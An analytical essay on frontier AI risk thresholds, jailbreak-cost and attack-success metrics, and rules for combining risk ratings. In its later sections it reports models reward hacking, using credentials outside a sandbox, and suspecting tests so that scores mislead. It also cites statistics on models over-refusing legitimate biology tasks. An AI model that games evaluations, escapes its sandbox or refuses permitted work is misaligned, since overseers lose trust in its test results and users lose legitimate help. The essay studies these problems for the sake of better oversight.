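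Safety margins catch some of these cases, because a model close to a threshold usually counts as over it. Google DeepMind's tracked levels also help, because duties begin earlier and grow in steps. Neither measure accounts for the combined risk across domains. If a developer allows a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe in each of four domains and its model reaches 90% of each limit, the combined chance is about 1 in 2,800.

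The EU Code requires providers to judge the overall risk but gives no method. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks mostly make decisions domain by domain and either leave the combined judgement implicit or omit it. Developers could combine the risks by adding up their probabilities, but only if they have estimated those probabilities.

### When tests cannot rule out a crossing

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its framework requires safeguards during development if a model "reaches" the Critical level. Read literally, that duty begins only when someone shows that the model has reached that level, so an uncertain result would not trigger it.

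Anthropic had the same problem with AI R&D-4, an earlier threshold for automating the work of entry-level researchers. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for all models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This meant Anthropic did much of what the threshold would have required without having to settle whether the model had crossed it.

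Even a more precise measurement can leave it unclear whether a threshold has been crossed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, which put the acceleration of AI progress at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the unredacted report that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that the factor had crossed 2 by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the error in any estimate of how fast AI is progressing.

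The best default is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when test results leave the question unresolved. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, since only the developer can reduce it by running better tests. Under the opposite rule, a company with crude tests would face fewer duties than one with good tests. Some safeguards would turn out to be unnecessary, but a developer can remove a filter later if new evidence shows that the model is below the threshold.

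Anthropic's current R&D threshold avoids part of the problem because the company can meet it by either expecting or observing a doubled pace of progress. As Zinner explains, much of the evidence on acceleration arrives late, so by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic made such a determination in November 2026, based on expected future models. However, outsiders can check a forecast only if the company publishes it.

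### Rewriting a threshold as models approach it

Anthropic added its first R&D threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and changed the wording again in February, April and July 2026. The timing of the February change looks bad because version 3.0 replaced the whole policy two weeks after the company described how hard AI R&D-4 had become to rule out. The current text has no threshold for automating entry-level research, only for replacing the entire research staff or doubling the pace of progress.

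The July change also made the threshold harder to cross. Suppose a chip shortage would have slowed progress from its usual ninefold growth a year to threefold, but AI assistance keeps it at ninefold. AI has doubled the pace, since ninefold growth equals two successive threefold gains, but progress is no faster than before, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace gives no strong reason to expect the runaway acceleration it wants to detect. That is reasonable for acceleration, but the company would now depend on AI for half its progress, which matters a great deal for oversight.

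There are also signs of good faith. Reaching AI R&D-4 required Anthropic to make a case about misalignment risk, and much of that duty remains under the separate misalignment threshold. The April change resolved a real ambiguity, since doubling researchers' productivity needn't double the pace of progress. And Anthropic judged the rewritten threshold met four months after the last revision, so it wasn't out of reach.

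There is clearer evidence that the duties have weakened. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with the division between company plans and industry recommendations. OpenAI also loosened its rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar.

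Developers should be allowed to revise their thresholds, because early ones are often badly designed. Anthropic demoted its original threshold for autonomous replication to a checkpoint after deciding that the abilities it described didn't justify stronger safeguards. The EU Code allows changes but requires developers to explain how and why in a changelog and to give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. A developer could go further and publish whether its latest model meets the threshold under both the old and the new wording, so that readers would know whether the revision had changed any duty that was about to apply.

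### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Every threshold depends on a judgement about how much risk people should bear, and nobody has settled how to make that judgement for AI. Aviation regulators set the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas AI companies mostly set their own limits. Caputo and colleagues think governments and the public should decide, because everyone bears the risk and competitive pressure gives companies reasons to be lenient.

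Developers increasingly estimate marginal risk, which is how much a model changes risk compared with some baseline, instead of setting an absolute level. The choice of baseline can decide the result. Ziosi and colleagues found companies comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each new model may be up to 10% riskier than the best one already on the market, ten successive releases can raise the risk per model to about 2.6 times its original level, even if every developer follows the rule.

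Marginal risk still matters for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. Anthropic's policy partly guards against misuse of this argument. The company must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

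Benefits complicate the judgement. Anthropic's risk reports have to explain whether benefits justify the risks, but Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that nobody can price. Caputo and colleagues would eventually count benefits too, but want to keep the focus on harm until researchers can compare the two properly. Some harms may never fit on a common scale. For example, there is no agreed unit for comparing a slightly higher chance of a pandemic, discrimination against some job applicants and a faster search for new medicines. It is also unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, or whether a large enough reduction in other risks could make up for it.

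## Single-number safety metrics and what they leave out

A single-number safety metric rates each model's safety, or how well its safeguards work, with one figure, so that anyone can rank models. Most of these metrics measure something narrower than risk, so they don't require weighing harms as different as a pandemic and discrimination against each other. The main kinds are the share of attacks that succeed, the average score on several safety benchmarks, and the money an attacker needs to defeat a model's safeguards.

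### Attack success rates

To calculate an attack success rate, testers send a model many harmful requests, each with some attempt to get around its safeguards, and count how many produce a harmful answer. If two of 100 requests produce one, the rate is 2%.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, publishes many such rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has these results for three models from November 2026:

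| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The weapons figures are the chance that a single attack succeeds. The reward hacking figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, with no attacker involved. The models rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them vary. An attack is about twice as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra for biological weapons and four times as likely for chemical weapons, and Gemini 4 Neon cheats ten times as often.

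A low success rate per attempt can understate the risk, because attackers can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 76% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards and a more than 99% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. Real attempts aren't independent, because some people are much better at breaking safeguards than others. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once.

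Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare because each study picks its own requests and definition of success. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* describes an audit of ten requests from a category for which a study had reported a success rate above 80%. Only one request clearly broke the rules, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine, including one for help with social media posts for a political campaign.

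Even within one study, a model's results can depend on the test conditions. Cisco, which sells network security, tested 15 models with single messages and then with longer conversations. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equal with single messages, at 2.2% and 2.7%, but were 11% and 25% in conversations. Three Amazon models became harder to break in conversations. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast was associated with a drop of 45 percentage points.

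A model that refused every request would have a perfect attack success rate of zero but would be useless. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many of the combinations refused legitimate tasks at least as often as hazardous ones, so their caution blocked a lot of legitimate research and added little safety.

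### Benchmark averages

An average over several benchmarks covers more ground than one attack success rate. The best-known example is HELM Safety, which researchers at Stanford University introduced in 2024. At the time, developers chose which safety tests to report. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, cite a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, of which developers had used only 12 on the most advanced models. The Stanford team ran the same five on 24 models:

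- BBQ: multiple-choice questions that reveal social bias
- SimpleSafetyTests: 100 plainly harmful requests
- HarmBench: harmful requests combined with jailbreaks
- AnthropicRedTeam: attacks that people wrote to provoke harmful behaviour
- XSTest: a mixture of safe and unsafe requests, to catch models that refuse too much

Together, the five cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control have no category of their own, so a high average is weak evidence about the risks that frontier safety frameworks address.

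The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the scores of six models from November 2025. A score of 1 is the best possible.

| Model | Average | HarmBench | Range on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.93–0.99 |
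| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.95–0.98 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.92–0.97 |

HarmBench accounts for nearly all the difference between the averages of these year-old models, because every model scored at least 0.92 on the other four benchmarks. Grok-4's average of 0.84 looks respectable, but a reader who saw only that figure would not know how badly the model did against jailbreaks. Benchmarks that almost every model passes raise the averages and push them closer together.

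### The cost of defeating safeguards

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published a metric of the expected cost, in dollars, of finding a reliable way around a model's safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain. The researchers tested four models in five domains, using 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 that an experienced tester had designed.

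The simplest version of the metric divides the money spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The search found 63 for Grok 4.5, at $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

This version treats ten slight variations on one idea as ten discoveries, and a real attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what a careful attacker would pay to find a first universal jailbreak. The attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests, drops it unless at least half succeed, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in total. The expected cost is then

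cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × n × r

where c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of candidates that survive the quick check, n is the number of candidates the attacker goes through for each success, and r is a correction for near-duplicates, equal to 1 when the successes are all distinct. Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, 20% of candidates survive, 1 in 50 succeeds, and r is 1.5. The attacker makes an average of 27 attempts per candidate and pays 0.02 × 27 × 50 × 1.5, or about $40.

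The estimates for the four models are:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

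Where the search found no universal jailbreak, the figure is a lower bound. The team is 95% confident that finding one this way, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200. An attacker using a different method might pay less, and the tests excluded some powerful kinds of attack.

The dollar amounts depend heavily on assumptions about the attacker. Without the quick check, the chemical figure for Grok 4.5 rises from $102 to $719. But the order of the models never changed when the team varied each of its main assumptions in turn. The order of the domains is less stable. Cyber is Grok 4.5's cheapest domain under the simple version, at $24, and its second most expensive, after biology, under the refined one. The formula also includes the price of an attempt, so a company that doubled its prices would double the estimated cost of breaking its model without improving its filters.

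Some of the apparent strength in the biology column may come from the automated grader's errors. When people checked a sample of its verdicts, they found that it had missed 33% of successful attacks in biology, against 11% in cyber. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score only 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. They can't be spread quite evenly, because the same process found ten universal biological jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3.

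A single dollar figure is also easy to overstate. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough for an attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". The technical report gives $58 as the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the team found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

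### What one number does well

Despite these problems, the case for single numbers is strong. Before FAR.AI's test, companies mostly compared each model's safeguards with those of their own previous model. That shows whether the safeguards have improved, but does little to help a buyer choose between two companies. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. FAR.AI ran identical attacks on four models under the same conditions, which at least makes a comparison possible.

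The tests are also cheap enough to repeat. The random search against Grok 4.5 cost about $3,700 in model fees, or $58 for each of 63 jailbreaks, while a human uplift study needs volunteers and supervision. Repeating the tests is important because companies change their filters without announcing it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biology test change from one day to the next.

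Numbers leave less room for vague claims than verbal descriptions do. A company can claim to have "sufficiently" reduced a risk whatever its tests found, but it can't easily describe $102 as strong protection. Numbers also show progress more clearly than written ratings. According to the UK government, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

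People without technical expertise can also act on a single number. A government department could refuse to buy any model whose safeguards cost less than $10,000 to break, and its purchasing staff wouldn't need to know any chemistry. FAR.AI suggests using its minimum standard for safeguards this way.

Some evidence suggests that a single ranking reflects real differences in robustness. NIST reported on a contest in which attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way around. This pattern would not appear if robustness were completely different for each kind of attack. Attackers also look for the model that is easiest to exploit, as FAR.AI points out, so public safety depends heavily on the weakest model, which a ranking identifies.

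### The argument for a profile

The argument for keeping the ratings separate is that harms differ in kind, each safeguard addresses particular harms, and an average hides the worst case.

Different kinds of harm have no agreed common unit, yet institutions routinely convert between them. Courts award money for both injury and discrimination, and a government with a fixed budget has to choose between preventing one and the other. If conversion is unavoidable, an explicit formula may be better than a manager's unstated judgment.

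That objection supports using a carefully weighted index, but none of the three metrics is one. Social bias and resistance to jailbreaks each make up a fifth of HELM Safety's average, apparently just because it has five benchmarks. FAR.AI's dollar figures measure what an attacker spends, not what the victims lose, so $164 for explosives and $206 for cyberattacks may correspond to very different amounts of harm.

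There is good evidence that a model's safeguards can be stronger in some domains than in others. A filter that recognises requests about pathogens may be useless against requests for malicious code, and companies have put more work into some filters than others. In FAR.AI's tests, Grok 4.5's safeguards held up in biology but broke with little effort in the other domains. Davies of AISI reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that eliciting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

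A profile can change a buyer's choice when models rank differently for different harms. The three models in Gray Swan's table keep the same order throughout, and no domain in FAR.AI's table reverses the order of its four models, but the order does change between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. Among the jailbreaks designed by the experienced tester, ten were universal in biology for Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more. Grok 4.5 is therefore safer for biological weapons, but the random search, which adds up all the domains, makes it look less safe than its predecessor.

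This matters most for decisions about one model. The $58 figure doesn't help a developer decide whether Grok 4.5's biological safeguards justify a release, and no column of FAR.AI's table helps a hospital that cares mainly about biased or unreliable answers.

Grok-4's average HELM Safety score hides a bad result. Publishing the worst score instead would still take only one number. The cost of attacking the cheapest domain is arguably the right measure against an attacker who would accept any weapon, but not against one with a specific aim. It also doesn't reflect improvements a company makes anywhere except its weakest point. If Grok 4.5's biological safeguards became ten times stronger, its cheapest domain would still cost $102 to attack.

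The premises hold, although the one about differing harms is a stronger objection to crude averages than to single numbers in general. Single numbers and profiles can also be combined. FAR.AI's table is a profile made up of single-number metrics, and it keeps most of the advantages of both. A buyer can set a minimum for each column, and a company can't hide a weak one. Publishing only the headline figure leaves out this detail and saves almost nothing.

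### Whether safety scores measure safety

Separate scores are of little use if they all measure the same thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure something other than general capability. They took many models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge and reasoning, and extracted the single factor that accounted for most of the variation between models. Many safety benchmarks closely followed that factor. A more capable model would score better on them even if its developer had done no safety work, and the developer could present the result as progress on safety.

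The result makes sense for some tests. A model needs knowledge to answer questions truthfully, for example, so learning more facts should raise its score on a truthfulness test. It is less obvious why knowledge should make a model refuse to help with a weapon.

Later evidence suggests that resistance to attack is largely separate from capability. In Davies's data, capability scores account for only about 10% of the variation between models in how well they resist jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). The time some models withstood attack rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, which Davies attributes to engineering effort rather than greater intelligence. The security company F5 (2026) similarly reported in August that openly available models were catching up with closed ones in capability but not in security. Neither source repeated the 2024 analysis across a wide range of benchmarks, so the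 criticism may still apply to question sets about ethics or truthfulness, though it does not seem to apply to attack success rates and cost-to-defeat figures.

The dollar figure measures a model's safeguards independently of its capability, so an assessor also needs a capability rating to judge the risk. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. A weak model that anyone could break for $1 might do less harm than a highly capable one that costs $10,000 to break.

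### When a model suspects a test

A score can also improve because a model has become better at recognising tests. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, shows how hard this is to detect. Anthropic placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often it used credentials or files from outside it. The model did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

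The drop from 39% to 3.1% may overstate the improvement in the model's tendency to respect limits, because Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

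Some arithmetic shows why the 3.1% can't be read without the 96%. Suppose the model breaks the rules at a rate v when it suspects a test and at a rate u when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test 96% of the time. Then

3.1% = 0.96v + 0.04u

If suspicion makes no difference, u and v are both 3.1%. If the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, v is zero and u is 78%. The measured rate is consistent with either case, or anything in between. In principle, suspicion alone could also account for the whole improvement over Mythos 5. A model that broke the rules 39% of the time when it didn't suspect a test, and never when it did, would score 0.04 × 39%, or 1.6%, which is better than Mythos 5.2's 3.1%.

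There are several reasons to doubt that it did. The 96% comes from AISI's tests of an earlier version, not from Anthropic's sandbox, and a model that considers the possibility of a test hasn't necessarily concluded that it is in one. Opus 5.5 scored almost the same as Mythos 5.2, although it presumably voiced less suspicion. Anthropic also tested the question more directly in an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, by suppressing the internal signals that represent awareness of being tested. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, its researchers report modest increases in some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and limited effects elsewhere. Part of the improvement in Mythos 5.2 is therefore probably real, but 3.1% is not a sound estimate of how often the model would break the rules in ordinary work.

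Anthropic could make the figure more informative by reporting the rate separately for scenarios in which the model showed no suspicion, but this would require many more scenarios. If the model showed no suspicion in only 4% of 1,000 scenarios, 40 would remain, and zero failures in those 40 would only rule out true failure rates above about 7%. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it. Repeating the suppression experiment on Mythos 5.2 would avoid both problems, if researchers could find the right signals.

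Making tests more realistic should help but is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and worked out who one of the human operators was.

OpenAI faces the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Real tasks should look less like a test than invented ones, but OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of evaluation limits what its alignment results show. In simulated attacks that AISI reported in September 2026, however, Astra misbehaved more often than earlier OpenAI models. Gonzales (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model's written reasoning is also harder to monitor. Evaluators look for signs in that reasoning that a model suspects a test,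 so the lower number of flags is harder to interpret.

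## Rules for combining several ratings into one verdict

A decision to train or release a model is yes or no, so a developer that keeps its ratings separate still has to combine them to decide. The usual rules are simple enough to calculate by hand, but they can give opposite verdicts on the same model. In this table, r₁ to rₙ are the ratings on n dimensions, and higher numbers mean more risk.

| Rule | Formula | Main assumptions |
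|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ, with weights that add up to 1 | The steps between levels are equal in size, and a good rating can make up for a bad one |
| Maximum | The largest of r₁, …, rₙ | A given level is equally bad on every dimension, and only the worst rating matters |
| Veto | Approve only if every rᵢ is at or below its limit Lᵢ | Each limit is right on its own, and nothing can make up for exceeding it |
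| Risk matrix | Look up the cell for a probability band and a severity band | Risks in the same cell deserve the same treatment |
| Expected harm | p₁h₁ + … + pₙhₙ, where pᵢ is the probability of a harm and hᵢ is its size | All the harms have a common unit, and only the average outcome matters |

### Averages, maximums and vetoes

Suppose an assessor rates a system from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions and gives it eleven 1s and one 3. The mean is 14/12, or 1.17, which looks safe. The maximum is 3, and a rule that vetoes any rating above 2 would block approval. If the 3 is for irreversible actions, there seems little reason to let the eleven low ratings offset it. A system with ten 1s and two 2s has the same mean but no high rating.

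Unequal weights only partly solve this. The dimension rated 3 would need half of the total weight to bring the mean up to 2, and the assessor would have to know in advance which dimension that would be.

Averages have a more basic problem, which is that most AI risk ratings are ordinal. Level 3 is worse than level 2, but nobody has established by how much. Suppose one system has two medium ratings and another has one low and one high. Which is riskier on average depends on the numbers that stand for the levels:

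| Numbers for low, medium, high | Mean of medium and medium | Mean of low and high | Riskier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 10 | 2 | 5.5 | The second |
| 1, 2.5, 3 | 2.5 | 2 | The first |

All three sets of numbers keep the levels in the same order, so the choice between them can't be justified from the ratings alone. Averaging is valid when the levels stand for measured quantities such as dollars lost, but few dimensions in AI frameworks have such a unit.

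The maximum doesn't depend on the labels in this way, so it ranks the second system as riskier under all three sets of numbers. But it requires "high" to be about equally bad on every dimension. A veto avoids this requirement by setting a separate limit for each dimension.

Under both rules, one mistaken rating can change the verdict. If an assessor wrongly gives a 3 on 2% of dimensions and the errors are independent, about 22% of systems that deserve no 3s will get at least one when rated on twelve dimensions. Adding a thirteenth dimension can raise a system's maximum but never lower it. Both rules also miss risks that build up across dimensions, since a system with twelve 2s has the same maximum as one with a single 2 and eleven lower ratings.

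### Twelve ratings in TrustX ARC

A scheme from July 2026 tries to use both the mean and the maximum. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score AI agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, the number of people a failure could affect, memory, reversibility and the sensitivity of the data. Users also place the agent on a separate autonomy scale from L1, where a person directs every action, to L5, where people can only watch. The scores then determine one of three tiers:

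- Low: every score is 1 and the mean is below 1.5.
- Medium: the highest score is 2, or the mean is at least 1.5. Autonomy levels L3 and L4 also lift an agent from low to medium in borderline cases.
- High: any score is 3, or the agent is at L5.

Liu and colleagues include the mean to separate the medium tier from the low tier, but as written it never changes the result, which depends only on the highest score and the autonomy level. If every score is 1, the mean is 1, so the second condition for the low tier always holds. A mean of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already puts the agent in a higher tier.

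Liu and colleagues illustrate the scheme with seven typical agents:

| Agent | Mean | Highest score | Number of 3s | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 2.33 | 3 | 4 | High |
| Tool-using agent | 2.08 | 3 | 2 | High |
| Physical agent, such as a self-driving car | 1.92 | 3 | 4 | High |
| Decision support | 1.42 | 3 | 1 | High |
| Transaction agent | 1.25 | 2 | 0 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 1.17 | 2 | 0 | Medium |
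| Code autocomplete | 1.17 | 2 | 0 | Medium |

The decision-support system only gives advice, but it handles regulated data such as medical records, which is enough for a 3. A mean with a cut-off of 1.5 would have hidden this, but a cut-off of 1.3 would have sorted all seven agents into the same tiers as the maximum did. These examples are therefore weak evidence that the maximum is better.

Changing one score can move an agent into a different risk tier. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, and their rubric gives a 3 for "full transaction execution authority". Yet they score the transaction agent 1 for the actions it may take, the score for agents that only read or advise. Correcting that score to 3 would raise the agent's mean only from 1.25 to 1.42, but it would move the agent from the medium tier to the high one.

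The scheme also relies on a 3 being similarly serious on every dimension, which is doubtful. Long-term memory and irreversible actions both score 3, so a recipe assistant that remembers a user's tastes from month to month would be in the same tier as a surgical robot.

Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that the rule is too strict. They give the example of software that listens to consultations. Britain's National Health Service introduced it despite its high-risk features, and they credit it with making clinical work much more efficient. They answer that low-risk properties should never offset a high-risk one, and that stricter governance will lead to better innovation in the long run, but they offer no evidence for the second claim. A better defence is that the high tier still allows a system to be used, with outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators,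 though it may also require the board's approval.

A false alarm therefore creates extra work, but a company whose agents are mostly in the high tier still has to decide which to review first. Counting the 3s would help, and unlike the mean, the count doesn't depend on arbitrary labels. It would put the autonomous and physical agents ahead of the decision-support system.

The scheme gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member. This can miss risks that arise only from the combination. Suppose one agent can read confidential company files but only answers staff, and another has no confidential information but sends customers messages through approved channels. Each might be in the medium tier. Once they can communicate, confidential files could reach customers, but the scheme still puts the group in the medium tier. Rating the connected system afresh would solve the problem. Liu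 and colleagues plan to extend the scheme to groups of agents.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix combines only two ratings, probability and severity. In a two-by-two matrix with both scales running from 0 to 1 and a cut at 0.5, a risk is high if both values are above the cut, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

The matrix then rates a risk with probability 0.49 and severity 0.9 as medium, and one with probability 0.51 and severity 0.55 as high. Their expected harms are 0.49 × 0.9 ≈ 0.44 and 0.51 × 0.55 ≈ 0.28, so the matrix ranks the smaller risk above the larger one.

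Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such errors can be systematic. Matrices do worst when the more probable harms tend to be less severe. Suppose the probability and severity of every risk add up to 0.75. A risk with probability 0.65 and severity 0.10 is rated medium, with an expected harm of 0.065. A risk with 0.375 on both scales is rated low, yet its expected harm is 0.14. Every medium risk in this set has a smaller expected harm than every low one, so a manager who always dealt with the higher-rated risk first would do worse than one who chose at random.

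More severe AI risks are plausibly less frequent, since models make small mistakes all the time and catastrophes are rare. Adding cells to a risk matrix helps, but a single cell can still cover too wide a range of severity. In the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, the "severe" level ran from about a hundred deaths to a million, so one risk could be ten thousand times as deadly as another in the same cell.

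Matrices work better when each band covers a factor of ten. If the assessor labels each band with its power of ten, adding the probability and severity labels gives the order of magnitude of the expected harm, because adding exponents multiplies the underlying quantities. For example, a probability of about 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and a severity of about 1,000 deaths (10³) give about 0.1 expected deaths (10⁻¹).

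### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Companies and governments have had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an alleged jailbreak that worked only for a narrow set of cyber tasks led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

Software security has a common scale for rating flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It runs from 0 to 10, and an international forum of incident response teams maintains it (PointGuard AI, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*). In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, proposed a similar system for jailbreaks, based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

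The Forum's scale probably grew out of a draft for cyber jailbreaks that Anthropic published in July, since the criteria are nearly the same. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic modelled the draft explicitly on CVSS and was writing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four axes:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
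- Breadth: how many kinds of target or task it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is 0, however easy the jailbreak is to find and use. Otherwise the total sets a minimum. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it:

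final level = the larger of T(g + b + w + d) and J

Here g, b, w and d are the scores on the four axes, T is the conversion from total to level, and J is the level that reviewers consider right.

Adding the scores assumes that a point on one axis is worth a point on any other. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other axes, and another scores 1 on all four. Both total 4, although the first gives an attacker expert-level help and the second only a little. Anthropic's draft partly corrects for this by letting reviewers raise the level when a single output is dangerous enough on its own, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They may also raise it when no quick fix exists or when combining the jailbreak with other known ones makes it worse.

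Adding the scores makes more sense if the axes are logarithmic, with each point on every axis multiplying the danger by the same amount. Adding points would then be equivalent to multiplying, as in the improved matrix. This would also explain why zero capability gain gets special treatment, since anything multiplied by zero is zero, but a sum gives that result only with an extra rule. Anthropic does intend each level to be several times more serious than the one below, but it is much less clear that one point of discoverability multiplies the danger by as much as one point of capability gain.

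The scale measures capability gain against the tools available at the time, so a level can go out of date. Anthropic gives the example of a model that finds a notorious software flaw from 2021. Finding it before anyone knew about it would have been a serious capability gain. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the gain and the level are both zero, although the model's output is the same.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

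The rules so far avoid asking how much harm to expect. Probabilistic risk assessment tries to answer that directly and express every risk in the same unit. Engineers have used it in spaceflight since the Apollo programme and in nuclear power. For a reactor, they list the sequences of events that could damage the core, estimate the probability of each step, and multiply. For AI, the expected harm per year from one pathway would be

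expected harm = f × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ × h

where f is how often the first event happens in a year, each q is the chance that the next step follows, and h is the harm at the end. Adding up the pathways gives the total, provided that no harm appears in two of them.

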